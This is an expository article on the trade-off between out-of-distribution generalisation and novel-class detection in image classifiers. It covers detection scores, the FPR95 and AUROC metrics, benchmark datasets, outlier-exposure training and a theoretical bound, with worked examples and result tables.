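# The trade-off between out-of-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution detection

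## Known classes in new conditions and classes never seen before

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a classifier's ability to label known classes correctly when conditions change. OOD detection is its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, especially those from classes missing from its training labels. A deployed classifier needs both abilities, but training that improves one often weakens the other. Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from image classification.

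*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a driving system trained on images of cars in sunny weather. The system should still label a car in snow as "car". But if a deer appears, every label the classifier could give is wrong because "deer" is not on its list, so the system should reject the image, for instance by alerting the driver.

### Two kinds of shift

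Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y behind the training set, and P′(x, y) for the distribution in deployment. In-distribution (ID) data come from P itself. Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the relation between input and label alone:

P′(x) ≠ P(x), while P′(y|x) = P(y|x)

The car in snow is an example of this, because the snow changes the pixels but not the correct label. In semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes outside the training label set Y. If Y′ is the label set of the new inputs, then Y′ ∩ Y = ∅, and inputs such as the deer are called novel-class inputs. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) states the two definitions in this form. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift more loosely, as any change in P(y|x), which would also include a known label whose meaning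 drifts.

The two shifts are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), points out that a new class also changes the distribution of inputs. A deer, for example, does not look like a car. A detector that responds to any change in the inputs will therefore respond to both the snow and the deer. The line between the shifts can also depend on what the classifier has in effect learned. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a model with only two classes, dog and vehicle. If training has produced what is in effect an animal-versus-vehicle classifier, a cat is arguably an unusual member of a known class, even though "cat" was never a label.

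P′ differs from P in both cases, so "out-of-distribution" fits both, and two research fields use the term. Researchers in domain generalisation assume a fixed set of classes and try to keep accuracy high under covariate shift. Those working on OOD detection mostly take "distribution" to mean "distribution of labels" and look for new classes. The fields have developed largely separately, and a claim of progress "on OOD data" may refer to either. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity leads people to believe results hold more widely than they do. They separate four meanings of the term: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

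In research on the trade-off, whether a detector should accept an input usually depends on the input's class. The car in snow should be accepted and labelled, and the deer should be rejected. Bai and colleagues adopt this rule, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes it part of the problem setting, but not everyone accepts it. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) records studies that accept all covariate-shifted inputs, others that reject all of them, and some that sort them individually. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for rejecting at least some, because a covariate shift can leave the classification task ill-posed even when the label set has not changed, as would presumably happen if snow hid the car.

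### From logits to an OOD score

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number for each class k, the logit fₖ(x). The class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k|x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

An OOD score is a single number computed from the network's response to an input, and the system accepts or rejects the input by comparing that number with a threshold. Researchers typically set the threshold using ID data alone, for example so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted, because they cannot know in advance which new classes will appear. Papers differ on whether a high score means the input is familiar or unfamiliar, so the sign needs checking before scores are compared across papers.

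The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k|x)

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced MSP as a baseline but showed that it works badly as a literal measure of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. This happens because the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. MSP is still useful because correctly classified inputs tend to get even higher values, and separating inputs with a threshold depends only on their order.

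Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which works on the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Here a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. The two scores are connected by a short identity:

log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ(x)

Adding the largest logit cancels the overall level of the logits, so MSP depends only on how far the top class is ahead of the others, while energy also depends on the level. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number received almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity, their largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. One class was far ahead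 in both cases, but the house number produced a much weaker response.

On that kind of network, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six test datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. FPR95 is the share of novel-class inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. On images of textures, however, energy was worse than MSP at ranking ID inputs as more familiar than novel ones. AUROC, which measures this ranking across all thresholds, fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

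Distance scores use the network's features, which are the activations just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, as given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, after scaling by the covariance of the features. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to their k-th closest neighbour. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists it among newer alternatives.

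All these scores can serve as post-hoc detectors, which are applied to an already trained classifier and don't change its predictions. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied four post-hoc scores to one CIFAR-10 network. FPR95 ranged from 32.45% to 41.96%, while accuracy on noisy images was 87.35% with every score because the network was the same. Switching post-hoc scores therefore doesn't affect accuracy on shifted inputs, though it can change how many correctly classified ones the detector rejects.

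Trained detectors alter the network itself. A common recipe adds a term to the training loss:

cross-entropy on ID data + λ × penalty on auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers are extra images from outside the known classes. The penalty is large when the network gives them a confident prediction or, in the energy version, a low energy, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary classification loss. With energy-based training, Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32%, and they report similar accuracy on ID data. However, this kind of training can change accuracy in snow or noise, which accuracy on ID data does not measure.

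### Why the two tasks interfere

The two goals are compatible because they concern different images. A human driver can easily recognise a car in snow and also notice that a deer is not a car. The difficulty arises in the classifier because one network supplies both the label and the score. Bai and colleagues make this explicit by writing the classifier and the detector with the same parameters θ.

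Suppose training raises the energy of deer-like outliers, which lowers their logits. Unless the network's features already separate deer from snow-covered cars, the same update also lowers the logits of the car in snow. Once those logits are low and close together, a small disturbance can put "truck" above "car". Zhang and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of uncertainty, since detection requires uncertain predictions on unfamiliar data, while generalisation requires predictions that stay confident and stable when the data shift. Ordinary training labels don't show which unfamiliar features should count as harmless.

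Ordinary training also does not guarantee features that would distinguish the cases. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it dogs. The network could label every training image correctly without features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in feature space. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, insensitivity to weather and background helps a network classify the car in snow, but the network may discard information that would have helped it detect the deer.

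How much this matters in practice varies. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, POEM, a method that trains on auxiliary outliers, reached an FPR95 of 3.32%. Its accuracy on noisy images was 78.89%, against 87.35% for the network trained without outliers. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, most of the outlier-trained methods in the same study lost almost no accuracy.

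### The datasets behind the results

Experiments on the trade-off need a source for each kind of input, and the same few datasets keep returning.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes | ID data |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather or digital distortion | Covariate shift |
| ImageNet-100, ImageNet-200 | Photographs from 100 or 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K | ID data |
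| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View | Novel classes |
| Textures | Patterns and surfaces | Novel classes |
| LSUN | Scene photographs, cropped (LSUN-C) or resized (LSUN-R) | Novel classes |
| Places365 | Indoor, natural and urban scenes | Novel classes |

CIFAR-10 includes deer among its ten classes, so experiments on it use house numbers and textures, rather than deer, as the unseen classes. A cropped house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in framing and source as well as in class, so a detector can do well on SVHN by responding to framing and source rather than class. The *ImageNet-OOD* paper similarly criticises several collections that researchers use as novel classes for ImageNet, including Textures, for coming from narrow domains and introducing unintended covariate shift.

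The corrupted images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images and also introduced a CIFAR-10 version. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog and Gaussian noise, which can appear in low-light photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the images for testing and discouraged training on them, because they wanted to measure robustness to corruptions that are new to the network. Bai and colleagues deliberately train on corrupted images, mixing them into unlabelled data to simulate deployment. Their accuracy figures therefore describe a type of corruption that was already present, without labels, during training.

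The main CIFAR-10 results in both Bai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use Gaussian noise rather than snow, and the choice of corruption greatly affects accuracy. Bai and colleagues also tested WOODS, an earlier method that trains a detector on unlabelled deployment data, under 19 corruptions in separate runs. It classified 88.10% of the snowy images correctly but only 52.76% of the noisy ones. Baseline accuracy also differs between papers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network, not trained for detection, classified 75.05% of the noisy images correctly in Bai and colleagues' experiments and 87.35% in Zhang and colleagues', so accuracy on shifted images means little without the baseline from the same study.

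## How shifted accuracy, FPR95 and AUROC are measured

Studies of the trade-off usually report ID accuracy, shifted accuracy, FPR95 and AUROC for each network. The two accuracies depend only on the labels the network predicts, while FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the OOD score. A claim that better detection lowers accuracy therefore relies on comparing one of the accuracies with FPR95 or AUROC, which are measured on different test data.

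### The four formulas

Let ŷ(x) be the predicted label, and let s(x) be an OOD score, signed so that higher values mean more familiar inputs. MSP already has this sign, but energy must be negated. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so its average over a test set is the fraction of inputs for which the statement is true.

ID accuracy = average of 1{ŷ(x) = y} over ID inputs

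Shifted accuracy = average of 1{ŷ(x) = y} over covariate-shifted inputs

FPR95 = average of 1{s(x) ≥ τ} over novel-class inputs, where the threshold τ accepts 95% of ID inputs

AUROC = P(s(a) > s(b)) + ½ P(s(a) = s(b)), for a random ID input a and a random novel-class input b

| Figure | ID inputs | Covariate-shifted inputs | Novel-class inputs | Uses the OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
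| Shifted accuracy | No | Yes | No | No |
| FPR95 | To set the threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Bai and colleagues report a separate FPR95 and AUROC for each collection of novel classes.

The average FPR95 depends on which of those collections are used. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, divides them into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes, which are easier to detect. The benchmark also excludes 1,305 scene images that overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, because accepting an image of a known class would otherwise count as an error. It tunes detectors on separate validation images, whereas some earlier researchers tuned theirs on the test images, which risked overoptimistic results.

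### Working the detection figures by hand

Suppose four known inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three novel inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes 12 pairs of one known and one novel input. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all three novel ones, the input at 0.6 outranks two, and the input at 0.3 outranks one. The known input scores higher in nine of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 75%.

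For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of four known inputs means accepting all four, so the lowest-scoring one sets the threshold at 0.3. That threshold also accepts two of the three novel inputs, those scoring 0.7 and 0.4, so FPR95 is 67%.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold moves from strict to loose. FPR95 describes a single point on that curve, so two curves with the same area can have very different FPR95 values.

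Suppose two detectors both give 100 known inputs the scores 1 to 100. A threshold that accepts scores of 6 and above keeps 95 of them. Detector A gives 80 of 100 novel inputs a score of 0 and scores the other 20 above every known input. Detector B gives all 100 novel inputs a score of 20.5.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| FPR95: novel inputs accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of known inputs | 20% | 100% |
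| Novel inputs accepted when the threshold keeps 80% of known inputs | 20% | 0% |
| Known inputs refused when the threshold catches 95% of novel inputs | 100% | 20% |

The two detectors have the same AUROC because each puts 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the right order. With detector A, 80 novel inputs score below every known input. With detector B, every novel input scores below the 80 known inputs that score 21 or more. A has a much better FPR95, but this depends on the choice of 95%. An operator willing to refuse a fifth of the known inputs would prefer B, which would then reject every novel input.

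The same divergence appears in real results. On house numbers, Bai and colleagues report almost the same AUROC for MSP and ODIN, 91.89% and 91.96%, but FPR95 is 48.49% for MSP and 33.35% for ODIN. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before taking the top softmax probability. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, likewise includes detectors that rank inputs well but do worse at a fixed threshold. It recommends deciding first whether ranking, false alarms or speed of detection matters most.

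Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on how common novel inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are novel and a detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It flags 80 novel inputs and 45 known ones, so about a third of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 are novel, it flags 8 of those and about 50 known inputs, so most of its alarms are false. Some studies therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of novel inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports it with one novel input for every five known ones.

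### AUROC below 50%

When AUROC falls below the chance level of 50%, the detector tends to rank novel inputs as more familiar than known ones. The simplest cause is a sign error in the score. Reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%.

AUROC can also fall below 50% when the score's sign is correct. Bai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and used energy as the score. AUROC on house numbers was 18.78%. Reversing the score would raise this to 81.22%, but it would lower the same network's AUROC on the resized scenes of LSUN-R from 88.86% to 11.14%. Someone who does not know which new classes will arrive therefore cannot choose the sign that suits them.

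A score with an AUROC of 50% can still carry information, because AUROC only measures how well the score separates known from novel inputs using a single cut, with known inputs on one side. If half the novel inputs score below every known input and half score above, AUROC is exactly 50%, but a rule that accepts only the middle range would separate the groups perfectly.

### Positive and negative

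Researchers disagree about which inputs to call positive, so "false positive" has no fixed meaning. Bai and colleagues call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is a novel input that the system accepts. Zhang and colleagues, in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call ID inputs negative, but their formula still counts accepted novel inputs, so both studies report the same quantity.

AUROC is safe from this confusion. Swapping the names while also reversing the score leaves every pair in the same order.

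FPR95 is less safe, because some papers that call novel inputs positive also change the calculation. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* treats novel inputs as positive and sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, so its false positive rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. The last row of the table above gives this quantity, which reverses the ranking of the two detectors, with A going from 20% to 100% and B from 100% to 20%. Both versions remain in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted novel inputs, while *MorphSNN* (2026) counts flagged ID inputs. Comparing FPR95 across studies therefore requires checking which group sets the threshold.

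### Six scores on one classifier

Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison includes six post-hoc scores computed from one network, which they took from earlier work. All six therefore share that network's ID accuracy of 94.84% and shifted accuracy of 75.05%. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC in brackets, both in per cent.

| Score | SVHN | Textures | LSUN-C | LSUN-R | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
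| MSP | 48.49 (91.89) | 59.28 (88.50) | 30.80 (95.65) | 52.15 (91.37) | 57.40 (84.49) |
| ODIN | 33.35 (91.96) | 49.12 (84.97) | 15.52 (97.04) | 26.62 (94.57) | 57.40 (84.49) |
| Energy | 35.59 (90.96) | 52.79 (85.22) | 8.26 (98.35) | 27.58 (94.24) | 40.14 (89.89) |
| Mahalanobis | 12.89 (97.62) | 15.00 (97.33) | 39.22 (94.15) | 42.62 (93.23) | 68.57 (84.61) |
| ViM | 21.95 (95.48) | 29.35 (93.70) | 5.90 (98.82) | 36.80 (93.37) | 21.95 (95.48) |
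| Nearest neighbour | 28.92 (95.71) | 39.50 (92.73) | 28.08 (95.33) | 29.75 (94.60) | 42.67 (91.07) |

ViM combines energy with a measurement taken from the network's features. Its Places365 entry is identical to its SVHN entry, probably because of a copying error. ODIN's Places365 entry is identical to MSP's, which is also suspicious.

On SVHN, FPR95 ranges from 12.89% with the Mahalanobis score to 48.49% with MSP. But the Mahalanobis score is the worst of the six on LSUN-C and Places365, so its SVHN result doesn't show that it is better overall.

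This spread is large enough to create or hide a trade-off. In the same comparison, VREx, a training method meant to improve generalisation, raised shifted accuracy from 75.05% to 76.90%. With energy as the score for both networks, FPR95 on the house numbers in SVHN rose from 35.59% to 55.92%, which looks like clearly worse detection. Comparing VREx with the ordinary network's MSP result would shrink the gap to about 7 points, and using the ordinary network's Mahalanobis result would widen it to 43, but neither comparison would isolate the effect of training because the score would have changed too. With energy for both networks, AUROC rose slightly, from 90.96% to 91.22%, so whether VREx harmed detection on SVHN depends on whether it is measured by FPR95 or AUROC.

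In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how results depend on the score at a larger scale, using 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. As ID accuracy rose above that of the standard training recipe, AUROC fell markedly for some scores and hardly at all for others. Any claim of a trade-off therefore has to specify the score used, and the evidence is stronger if the trade-off also appears with other scores.

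### What the four figures leave out

AUROC gives every ID input equal weight, including those the classifier mislabels. Yang and colleagues separated the two groups on *ImageNet-OOD*, their collection of 31,807 novel-class images chosen to resemble ImageNet in everything but class. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC on correctly labelled inputs + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC on mislabelled inputs

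MSP scored 86.9% on correctly classified images and 54.7% on misclassified ones, against 85.4% and 62.4% for energy. An ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network in these tests, is roughly 76% accurate, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives overall scores of about 79.2% for MSP and 79.9% for energy. Energy scores slightly higher overall because it is better at accepting images that the classifier then gets wrong, which is a doubtful advantage if the detector is meant to prevent errors.

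The more serious omission for the trade-off is that none of the three metrics measures how often the detector rejects covariate-shifted inputs, such as snowy or noisy images. The FPR95 threshold is set so that the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, but this doesn't determine what share of shifted inputs it rejects. FPR95 and AUROC exclude shifted inputs. Shifted accuracy includes them but ignores the detector, so a car in snow that the classifier labels "car" counts as correct even if the detector rejects the image.

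The missing number can change the result considerably. Suppose the detector for the network with 75.05% shifted accuracy refuses 40% of the noisy images. The system would accept and correctly label 60% of all noisy images if the detector refused mislabelled images first, but 35.05% if it refused only correctly labelled ones. All four reported figures would be the same in both cases.

Yang and colleagues measured these refusals directly. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of the novel images in *ImageNet-OOD*, then measured the share of correctly classified images that it also rejected. On clean ImageNet images, MSP rejected 18% and energy 19.3%. These rates rose to 53.6% and 67.4% on corrupted images, and to 41.9% and 61.2% on paintings, toys and other renditions of the known classes. The nearest-neighbour score rejected 92.3% of the correctly classified corrupted images. Some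 benchmarks now put shifted inputs in the group the detector should accept, and some metrics score labelling and rejection together, but the four-column format remains common in work on the trade-off.

Results for WOODS, the method that trains a detector on unlabelled deployment data, show how misleading that format can be. In one experiment by Bai and colleagues, it reached an FPR95 of 2.11% and an AUROC of 99.52% on house numbers. The simulated deployment data were 40% clean images, 50% noisy images and 10% house numbers, so an ideal detector would have flagged 10% of the data. At the threshold built into its training, WOODS flagged 58.49%. House numbers can account for at most 10 of those percentage points, and clean images for about 2 if the detector met its training target of flagging no more than 5% of them. The remaining 46 or so must be noisy images of known classes, so the detector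 flagged about nine in ten of the noisy images.

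## Why training on outliers can lower accuracy on shifted inputs

Training on auxiliary outliers improves detection and barely changes accuracy on clean images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured a classification error of 5.16% before such training, 5.32% after outlier exposure and 4.87% after energy training. They did not measure accuracy on shifted images. Zhang and colleagues tested similarly trained networks on noisy images and found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and energy training by about 8.

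### Two penalties on outliers

Outlier exposure, the method of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, usually starts from a trained classifier and continues training it on labelled images and outliers together. The loss is

average of −log p(y|x) over labelled images + λ × average of H(U; p) over outliers

H(U; p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x̃)

Here x̃ is an outlier, K is the number of classes, and H(U; p) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the network's prediction p. The cross-entropy is lowest, at log K, when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes the minimum is 2.30, while a prediction of 91% "truck" and 1% for each other class gives a cross-entropy of 4.15. For images, the paper sets λ to 0.5, a weight chosen to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible.

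Energy training uses two margins instead:

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over labelled images + average of max(0, m_out − E(x̃))² over outliers

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so m_in lies below m_out. Zhang and colleagues set m_in to −25 and m_out to −7, which penalises labelled images with energy above −25 and outliers with energy below −7. (Liu and colleagues' text mistakenly swaps the candidate values, putting m_in above m_out.) The penalty usually has a weight of 0.1.

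Outlier exposure penalises any departure from a uniform prediction on an outlier, whereas the energy penalty falls to zero once the outlier's energy reaches the margin, whatever its class probabilities are.

### How uncertainty spreads to shifted images

Covariate-shifted images appear in neither part of the loss. Training on outliers changes their predictions because the same weights process both.

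The last layer shows how this happens. Write h(x) for an image's features and wₖ for the weights of class k, so that the logit is fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x), leaving out the constant term. One gradient step of size η on the outlier exposure penalty for x̃ changes the last-layer weights, and with them the logits of every other image x:

change in fₖ(x) = −ηλ × (p(k|x̃) − 1/K) × h(x̃) · h(x)

For the outlier that the network classified as a truck with 91% probability, the middle factor is 0.81 for "truck" and −0.09 for every other class. The step therefore lowers the truck logit and slightly raises the rest. It does the same to a noisy photograph of a real truck, by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two feature vectors. Standard residual networks have no negative features at this layer, so the dot product cannot be negative, and the step never raises the noisy photograph's truck logit.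 The step also changes earlier layers, and those changes too tend to shift the outputs in the same direction for images that the network represents similarly.

The same push acts on clean trucks, but the training data contain labelled clean trucks, so the cross-entropy term restores their logits. This correction helps with a noisy truck only to the extent that the network represents it like a clean one. Accuracy on clean images should therefore stay about the same while accuracy on shifted images falls, most of all for corruptions that make known classes look like the outliers.

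### The sensitive-robust theorem

Zhang and colleagues formalise this intuition as a lower bound, which they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. The bound uses the total variation distance between two predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they assign all their probability to different classes.

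For two networks f and f′, let disp(f, f′) be their average total variation distance over a set of inputs. The disparity discrepancy between shifted and novel inputs is

d = the largest value of disp on shifted inputs − disp on novel inputs, over all pairs f, f′

The pairs range over every network in the family under study. If d is small, two networks that agree on novel inputs cannot disagree much more on shifted ones. Theorem 1 then states

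shifted loss ≥ C − √2 × average of √(H(U; p) − log K) over novel inputs − 2d

The shifted loss is the average cross-entropy on covariate-shifted images, and C does not depend on the network. As predictions on novel inputs approach a uniform distribution, the square-root term shrinks to zero, which raises the lower bound on the shifted loss.

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the detection penalty is close to log K, predictions on novel inputs are close to uniform in total variation. Zhang and colleagues then compare the network with one whose predictions are as uniform as possible on both novel and shifted inputs. The two networks nearly agree on novel inputs, so if d is small, they must nearly agree on shifted inputs too. Near-uniform predictions on shifted inputs are far from the true labels, which gives the lower bound on the loss.

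The theorem is about novel inputs at test time, so it applies to any detector based on softmax probabilities, whether or not it was trained on outliers. It does not directly apply to networks with a separate output for detection.

### When the bound has any force

The size of C follows from the proof. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, the total variation distance between a true label and the uniform distribution is 0.9, so C is at most 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the theorem is informative only if its right-hand side is above zero. Even with perfectly uniform predictions on novel inputs, d must be below 0.4 for this to hold, and d can be as large as 1.

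There is reason to doubt that d is so small, because it depends on the most extreme pair of networks in the family, and large networks are flexible. If some pair agrees on all house numbers but gives different confident labels to all noisy CIFAR-10 images, d is 1 and the bound is at most −1.2.

Zhang and colleagues argue that d is small because novel inputs are diverse and some closely resemble known classes. They illustrate this with look-alike images but don't estimate d. The images show that the hardest novel inputs are close to known ones, but d is a difference between averages over whole distributions, so a few look-alikes among thousands of house numbers and textures would barely change it.

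The proof doesn't require the labelled images to be shifted, so the same bound holds for clean images, with d measured between clean and novel inputs. Yet outlier training hardly changes clean accuracy, presumably because the labelled training data, which the theorem leaves out, protects it.

### Loss is not accuracy

The theorem also bounds cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and a very uncertain network can have high cross-entropy but still label every image correctly. Suppose a ten-class network assigns probability 0.19 to the correct class and 0.09 to each of the other nine on every shifted image. Its cross-entropy is −log 0.19 = 1.66, about twice the largest value the bound can take, but its accuracy is 100%.

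Uncertain predictions are still easier to change. If the correct class has a probability of 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each, the correct logit is only 0.75 above the others. The gap is about 6.8 when the correct class has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally. How often a disturbance closes the smaller gap depends on the images and the network, so accuracy still has to be measured despite the theorem.

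### The argument for energy training

Energy training does not ask for uniform predictions, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it directly. Zhang and colleagues connect the two through the gradient. For an outlier below the margin, the derivative of the penalty with respect to logit k is

2 × (m_out − E(x̃)) × p(k|x̃)

Gradient descent therefore pushes hardest on the largest logit. As that logit falls towards the others, the prediction becomes more uniform, and they infer that a network near convergence will tend to give outliers high-entropy predictions. (Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 for a certain prediction and 2.30 for a uniform one over ten classes.)

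The effect is in the right direction but can be tiny. For an outlier with one logit at 11 and nine at 0, lowering the top logit to just under 7 brings the energy up to the margin of −7, where the penalty stops. The top class still has a probability of about 99%. Ten equal logits of 4.7 would also satisfy the margin, but the penalty does not favour that solution over the confident one.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether energy training makes shifted predictions uncertain. With outliers from ImageNet-RC, a shrunken version of ImageNet-1K, average entropy on shifted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.11 to 1.05. With TIN-597, another set of small ImageNet photographs, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Accuracy on noisy images still fell by 3.7 points with TIN-597, so a general rise in uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Clean accuracy also fell by 0.7 points, which suggests some broader damage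 to the classifier.

A more direct test supports the role of uncertainty in the ImageNet-RC case. As part of their proposed remedy, Zhang and colleagues added a term that keeps predictions on outliers close to the original ones. With this term, the energy-trained network's accuracy on noisy images was 87.45%, about the same as before outlier training.

### Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images

The main comparison uses a 40-layer wide residual network, Gaussian noise as the covariate shift and six collections of novel classes. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

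| Outliers | Training | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary, MSP score | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| None | Ordinary, energy score | 96.11 | 87.35 | 32.45 |
| ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| ImageNet-RC | Energy margins | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| ImageNet-RC | POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 |
| ImageNet-RC | Prior network | 95.69 | 85.52 | 4.28 |
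| TIN-597 | Outlier exposure | 95.94 | 80.51 | 11.60 |
| TIN-597 | Energy margins | 95.38 | 83.67 | 19.36 |
| TIN-597 | POEM | 95.44 | 83.17 | 24.34 |
| TIN-597 | Prior network | 94.39 | 79.23 | 17.27 |

Zhang and colleagues list outlier exposure under the name "Entropy". POEM picks 50,000 outliers from a pool of 400,000, favouring those near the boundary between known and unfamiliar inputs. A prior network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, and its training makes that distribution flat on outliers.

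Every outlier-trained network in the table has lower shifted accuracy than the ordinary one. Outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC lowered accuracy by 14.78 points under noise but only 0.07 points on clean images. The loss under noise is far larger than the standard deviation of the network's shifted accuracy between runs, which was 3.87 points. On CIFAR-100, the same training lowered shifted accuracy from 55.95% to 45.48%.

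However, the loss of shifted accuracy that comes with better detection depends on the outliers used in training. With ImageNet-RC, the prior network beat outlier exposure on both measures and lost less than 2 points of shifted accuracy. With TIN-597, it lost 8 points, more than any of the other three. A theory based only on how uncertain a network is on novel inputs could not easily explain this reversal.

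Results from POEM don't consistently support the idea that harder outliers reduce accuracy more. POEM concentrates on outliers that are hard to tell from known classes, so under the similarity argument it might do more harm than ordinary energy training. On CIFAR-10, the two had almost the same shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-100, POEM was 6 points worse with ImageNet-RC and 2.5 points better with TIN-597. This is only a rough test, because POEM trained its networks from scratch while energy training fine-tuned an existing one.

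### Varying the weight of the penalty

Because differences between methods could come from many parts of the training procedure, Zhang and colleagues also varied λ alone, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC. Shifted error is 100% minus shifted accuracy.

| Outlier exposure: λ | Shifted error | FPR95 | Energy training: λ | Shifted error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 | 0 | 9.55 | 20.57 |
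| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 | 0.0001 | 9.46 | 14.69 |
| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 | 0.001 | 10.32 | 13.54 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 | 0.01 | 16.43 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 | 0.1 | 24.38 | 6.11 |

This is the best evidence that the penalty itself causes the loss of accuracy. It also shows that the usual weights sacrifice accuracy for little further improvement in detection. For outlier exposure, a weight of 0.0005 achieves most of the improvement in detection and lowers accuracy by 4 points. Raising the weight to 0.5 reduces FPR95 by less than 3 further points and lowers accuracy by another 5. With energy training, the smallest weight reduces FPR95 by almost 6 points without lowering accuracy. A developer who checks only clean accuracy would have little reason to prefer the smaller weights.

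The ordinary network's error on shifted inputs is 12.65% in the main results but 9.55% in the zero-weight row, although Zhang and colleagues describe the settings as the same. The gap is more than five times the standard deviation across runs, so it is unlikely to be chance, and they don't explain it. The zero-weight network may have gone through the extra 20 epochs of fine-tuning without a penalty and improved. In that case, 9.55% would be the fairer baseline for the fine-tuned networks, and the main table would understate how much the penalty raises their error.

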